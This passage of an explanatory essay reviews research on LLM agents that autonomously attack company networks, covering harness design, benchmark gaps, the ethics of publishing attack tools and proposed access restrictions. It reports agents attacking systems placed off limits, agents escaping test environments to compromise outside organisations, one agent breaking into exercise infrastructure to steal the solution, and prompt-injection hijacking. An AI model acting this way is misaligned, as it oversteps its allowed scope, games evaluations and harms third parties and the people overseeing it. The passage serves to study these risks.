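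Captured domains are a better basis for comparison. In 2025 an agent mostly obtained single accounts, and within two years a newer one often took control of the entire network. Much of this improvement very likely comes from the models, because the new harness is simple and adds little expertise about attacks.

### Are elaborate harnesses still needed?

The core of the new Cochise is 630 lines of code. By Happe and Cito's count, PentestGPT has 1,822 lines, not including the Anthropic coding agent it runs on. Incalmo, another system for attacking networks, has 4,902, and the general security agent CAI has 9,100. Researchers could simplify their harnesses as models improved. In a talk, Happe traced an early part of this change to GPT-4-Turbo, after which harnesses needed less code to run tools and interpret the model's output.

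Happe and Cito therefore ask whether specialised harnesses are only a temporary aid for weak models. In a pilot test on GOAD, they tried mini-SWE-agent, a minimal software engineering harness with no long-term planning. It made the first break-in but did not progress to a multi-stage takeover. They tested it with only one model, so another model might not need a separate planner.

Tests of the Incalmo harness suggest that the harness can matter more than the model. With Incalmo, the LLM chooses general actions and specialised programs turn them into exact commands. According to Campus Technology's *Research* (2025), models using it had at least partial success on nine of ten test networks and completed the attack on five. Small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded fully on five networks, while larger models without Incalmo failed entirely. The models tested are now old, and Incalmo's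 developers ran the study themselves.

Models also did better with an elaborate harness in a more recent test on GOAD. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, dos Santos (2026) tested nine models with NeuroSploit, an open-source harness that he develops. Models using NeuroSploit covered 96–100% of the known attack techniques in GOAD, while models with the same tools but no harness covered 21–54% and produced 3.2 times as many false positives. With NeuroSploit, Claude Opus 4.8 took over all three domains in 134 minutes.

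Dos Santos has an interest in the outcome, and his set-up was easier. His agent started with a valid username and password, while Cochise had to obtain its first account itself. NeuroSploit also contains 22 specialised agents for Active Directory and seven prepared attack sequences, which cover many of the weaknesses planted in GOAD. A high score therefore partly reflects how well these preparations match the test. Only three of the nine models, all versions of Claude Opus, were also tested without the harness.

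The two sets of results are compatible because Cochise needed only one route to each domain, while dos Santos counted how many kinds of attack the agent found. A criminal may do well with a simple harness, but a tester who has to report as many weaknesses as possible could still benefit from an elaborate one.

Happe and Cito give other reasons to keep a harness. It can make small models more useful, and it records every run in the same format, which makes models easier to compare. It can also send risky commands to a person for approval. Cochise runs on a different computer from the attack machine, so the agent cannot change its own instructions or logs.

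### What GOAD leaves out

GOAD is now too easy to distinguish well between the strongest models. Happe and Cito compare it to the badly maintained network of a small or medium-sized company. It also lacks the internal barriers many companies use to separate their systems. The attack machine starts inside the network, so the experiments do not test whether an agent could get in by phishing or by breaking through the outer defences.

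The most important thing missing from GOAD is probably an active defender. Nobody investigates alarms, disconnects the attack machine or changes a stolen password, so the agent does not need to avoid detection. A company that used such an agent would also have to worry about damage. The researchers recommend rebuilding GOAD after every run because Cochise's actions are invasive and destructive, and the journal version concludes that safety concerns make human oversight necessary.

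These gaps are common in the field. Happe and Cito (2025) reviewed 19 papers on 18 attack systems, including three of their own, in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*. All but two tested attacks on single computers, and none of the tests had an active defender. Several used competition puzzles in areas such as cryptography and forensics, which are not typical work for penetration testers.

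Happe and Cito recommend running each model at least five times and comparing it with human testers or conventional tools. They also advise researchers to change the names and passwords in a practice system for each test, and to include hidden markers that would reveal whether the system was in a model's training data. Their GOAD studies include enough runs and publish the logs, but neither compares the agent with a human tester or a conventional tool on the same network.

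*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers and found that agents still performed poorly on multi-stage attacks and that competition-style tests tend to overstate real-world ability. Many of those papers used weaker models than the 2026 Cochise experiment, so the first finding may already be out of date. The second is harder to dismiss because in CTFusion, one benchmark in the survey, success fell by 29% after its developers removed 71 cases of memorised solutions.

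Another benchmark, PACEbench, included tasks with web application firewalls, which filter out suspicious requests to a website. Every agent scored zero on those tasks. PACEbench dates from 2025 and newer models may do better, but the result suggests that even one working defence can make a large difference.

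## What do Happe and Cito say about the danger, and why do they publish?

Happe and Cito have argued since 2023 that nobody can keep attackers from using LLMs, so defenders need to know what the models can do. This is their main reason for publishing their code and logs. By 2026 they were more worried and advised companies to restrict access to models good at hacking. That advice is hard to reconcile with one of their own releases, a small model trained to take over Linux machines.

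### How their views changed

In *Getting pwn'd by AI*, Happe and Cito wrote that "the genie is out of the bottle". They expected attackers to try fully automated hacking because experiments cost so little. They argued that companies could not prevent this by keeping models on their own servers, since some models run on private computers and Meta's LLaMA had already leaked. They estimated that an attacker could adapt such a model to malicious work for less than $1,000. Built-in safeguards offered little protection either, because GPT-3.5's refusals were rare and unreliable. Happe and Cito concluded that defenders would have to use LLMs too.

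*LLMs as Hackers* repeated that the threat could no longer be contained but offered some reassurance. Models that ran locally without safety filters were not yet good enough at privilege escalation, and the capable cloud models were expensive and had filters, although users could bypass the filters. Local models have since become good enough, partly because of Happe and Cito's later work on small models.

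In 2025 Happe and Cito put more weight on the benefits. They suggested in their network study that autonomous agents could bring penetration tests to organisations that cannot afford professionals. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), a review of the field's first two years, names small businesses and non-profits as examples.

In the review, Happe and Cito also speculate about why LLMs are so good at this work, drawing partly on Happe's 13 years as a tester. Company networks resemble each other, since over 90% of the world's largest companies use Active Directory, and the web is full of step-by-step accounts of how to attack them. A model can therefore match what it sees to something in its training data. LLMs also cope well with incomplete or outdated information, such as when a server crashes during a test, and a wrong guess often does little harm because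 testers try many ideas anyway. The model's maker pays for the training, and each new model includes knowledge of newer attacks.

The same review lists obstacles to using agents on real networks, including inconsistent results, the loss of privacy with cloud models, and cost. An agent that uses a reasoning model can cost thousands of dollars in a few hours. Safety is probably the most serious problem. In the GOAD experiments, some models attacked systems that their instructions had explicitly placed off limits, and one model abandoned its task for an unrelated one. An outsider could also hijack an agent by planting instructions in text that it reads. It is unclear who would be liable if an agent shut down a power plant during a test.

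By 2026, Happe and Cito found the improvement in off-the-shelf models since their first network study "especially concerning". They noted that providers were increasingly adopting structured access, where a model is available only through a service that lets the provider monitor and restrict its use.

Happe and Cito develop this concern with Jasmin Wachter of the University of Klagenfurt in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). They argue that AI agents favour attackers in the short term, even if they eventually make good defence cheaper. Older attack tools had three limits: their behaviour was predictable, their effects were confined to a chosen target, and using them took skill. Some tools lacked one of these. Metasploit, for example, gave many more people access to ready-made attacks, but the attacks came from a fixed collection and the user chose the target.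 Agents weaken all three limits at once, so no limit can make up for the loss of another.

They also became less optimistic about the effect on people. In 2023 they thought an AI sparring partner could help train beginners and that keeping a person involved would reduce the ethical problems. Three years later, Happe and colleagues expected companies to prefer fully autonomous tools. They warned that agents could take over the simple tasks beginners learn from, leaving too few experts to supervise the agents.

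Their evidence for an attacker's advantage is mixed. The volunteers who maintain cURL, a widely used networking tool, stopped paying rewards for security reports in early 2026 after receiving many worthless AI-written ones. The share of valid reports had fallen from about 15% to 5%. But the reports have since improved so much that they now spend hours a day on good ones. Mozilla made 423 security fixes to its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, and credits Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with many of them.

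Defenders who maintain software can clearly benefit from the same models. A small company with a neglected network gains much less, because it still has to install the fixes and correct its own settings. The claim that attackers have the advantage is more convincing for companies like this.

### Was the 2023 forecast right?

Attackers took a while to try full automation. Happe and colleagues reviewed the abuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published in 2024 and 2025. Criminals and suspected state groups mostly used LLMs to speed up familiar work, such as gathering information, debugging malicious software and writing phishing messages. One operation went further and had an LLM decide the actions of about 100 fake social media accounts meant to influence political opinion. In June 2025, OpenAI reported that attackers were looking into LLM-driven penetration testing.

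Two cases from July 2026 closely match the forecast. Citing news reports, Happe and colleagues describe JadePuffer as the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by an LLM. In the other case, attackers used an open-source harness to break into Thailand's finance ministry autonomously. These cases show that autonomous hacking has moved beyond practice networks, though two are too few to show how common such attacks are.

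Similar evidence came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and limited public access to it.

The 2023 paper was less accurate about restrictions. Happe and Cito thought keeping models on company servers was not a feasible protection. But they later reported that autonomous penetration testing had, until recently, required models hosted this way, because the models people could run themselves were too weak. Providers therefore had some control over attackers' most capable tools for two or three years, although their safeguards often failed.

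The 2023 paper also concentrated on malicious users and did not predict accidents at AI companies. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments during hacking evaluations and compromised outside organisations. OpenAI's agent broke into the exercise's infrastructure to steal the solution. These incidents are closer to the safety problems in the 2025 review, where agents ignored limits set by people who meant no harm.

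### What rules do they want?

Happe and colleagues generally favour models with published weights because defenders can inspect and use them freely. But they recommend that companies keep the weights of models with offensive abilities private and check the identity of anyone who wants access. This is a clear change of emphasis since 2023. Their recommendation doesn't depend on restrictions stopping every attacker, because they present restrictions as a way to gain time until defenders are better prepared or technical safeguards become reliable.

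They acknowledge that restrictions can also hurt defenders. After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff wanted to investigate using Anthropic's Opus. Its cybersecurity safeguards blocked the work, so they switched to a model with published weights. Access to models also depends largely on American and Chinese companies, so Happe and colleagues want governments elsewhere to fund locally trained ones.

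In 2023 Happe and Cito called dual-use regulation, which covers goods with both peaceful and harmful uses, "clumsy" when applied to software. The 2026 paper supports international rules, provided they have narrow definitions and explicit exemptions for research. It cites the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that has covered intrusion software since 2013. Security researchers protested that the new controls would obstruct ordinary work, such as reporting flaws across borders. The United States declined to implement the controls as written, and negotiators later narrowed them.

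Happe and colleagues also want regulated industries to keep a person in charge of AI agents. They recognize that human approval helps an honest tester prevent accidents but doesn't stop a criminal, who can simply approve the attack.

### The case for open release

Happe and Cito believe that "open security tooling ultimately enhances collective cybersecurity". Published code lets other researchers check and compare results. Published logs help defenders learn how an LLM attacker behaves and how to tell it from a human one. The logs also let people without the hardware for a practice network study real runs.

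Happe and Cito give two more arguments for publishing Cochise. They say the harness is so small that its hacking ability comes from the model, which they did not make. They also say criminals usually take ready-made attack tools instead of building their own from research code. This second argument is weaker after the Thai attack, because a published harness can become a ready-made tool.

The first has a problem too, which Happe and colleagues describe in a thought experiment. Someone publishes an agent with good safeguards, and a user later connects a stronger model that gets around them. They argue that blaming the developer would be unfair because nobody could have foreseen this. But after several years of rapid progress, anyone who publishes a harness today can foresee that stronger models will run in it.

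Other researchers have been more cautious. In *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (2025), Happe and Cito examined how researchers justified their work in 16 papers on 15 attack prototypes. Three of the papers were their own. They collected the papers from surveys and from citations of the two earliest prototypes, and analysed them with the same method they had used for their interviews.

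Thirteen of the 15 prototypes came with some discussion of ethics. The most common justification, given for 60%, was that defenders must prepare. Researchers claimed that 20% of the prototypes, including some also justified by that argument, were too weak for real attacks. Happe and Cito did not always find this claim of weakness convincing. Incalmo's developers, for example, reported strong results on their test networks but wrote that the system's few exploits limited the harm it could do.

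Ten of the 15 teams released their code, and three more printed example prompts. Richard Fang and colleagues, who built agents that attack websites and exploit software flaws, withheld both from the public. They cited the security custom of describing attacks only in general terms, and judged that the risks of release outweighed the benefits.

Happe and Cito replied that this custom is for specific flaws. A researcher who finds one can tell the software's maker and wait for a fix, but a general attack agent has no single maker to notify. They compared agents to established tools that testers publish openly, such as sqlmap, and preferred human oversight to secrecy. Their reply explains why the usual disclosure procedure doesn't fit, but it doesn't show that release is safe. In 2026 Happe and colleagues cited the same lack of a specific target as one reason agents are harder to control.

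A 2026 revision of the study, retitled *Recognition Without Mitigation*, covers 54 papers and is much more critical. Of these papers, 57% recognised that their work could be misused, but only 15% described a concrete measure against it. In 91%, the researchers protected their own laboratory from accidents. In nine papers, researchers got around a model's safeguards, and none reported this to the provider. Happe and Cito trace such workarounds to the field's two founding papers, including their own from 2023. Of the papers that released code or prompts, 70% acknowledged possible misuse, compared with 44% of those that withheld them, so Happe and Cito do not find that secrecy goes with greater care.

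### Do better small models undermine restricted access?

A provider can monitor customers and suspend their accounts, but nobody can do this when a model runs on a private computer, or recall its weights once they are public. Research that makes small models better at attacking systems therefore weakens the protection that Happe and colleagues recommend.

The defence that the ability lies in the model is also weaker here. Probst and colleagues published techniques that, together with hints, took two small models from succeeding on one test machine to succeeding on eight. Normann and colleagues released the trained model with its training data and code, so in that case Happe, Cito and their co-authors did create the capability.

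Both papers acknowledge the risk. Probst and colleagues write that their work could make misuse easier, but that defenders need to understand what local models can do. They also stress that testers handle confidential data and that relying on a foreign provider is risky because it could cut off access. These are good reasons to develop small models for testers, but not to make them available to everyone. Some companies that sell attack tools check their customers' backgrounds first, and researchers could do something similar.

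The paper by Probst and colleagues offers defenders more specific benefits than many such papers do. Small models had more trouble finding weaknesses than exploiting them, so the researchers recommend hiding information that an intruder could use and watching for systematic searches. They also suggest planting decoys, since small models tend to repeat themselves and could waste time on them. The researchers have not yet tested how well the decoys work.

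Normann and colleagues say they limited the risk by using only known weaknesses, isolated machines and a fixed set of tests. The isolation protected outsiders during the experiments but does not prevent misuse of the released model, which is the gap that Happe and Cito criticise in other papers. In the ethics section, Normann and colleagues argue that release allows independent checks and defensive research, but they do not discuss giving the model only to vetted users.

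The immediate harm from this model is probably small. It attacks single Linux machines through well-documented mistakes and did poorly on a type of weakness it was not trained on. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights are also public, did better on the same test. Criminals can rent the hardware to run it, so withholding the small model would have done little to stop them.

The training method may matter more in the long run. Normann and colleagues expect it to work for other security tasks in which a program can check success, and other people could apply it to stronger small models. In their 2026 checklist, Happe and Cito ask researchers to explain how future models could change the risks of their work, but neither small-model paper's ethics section includes such an explanation.
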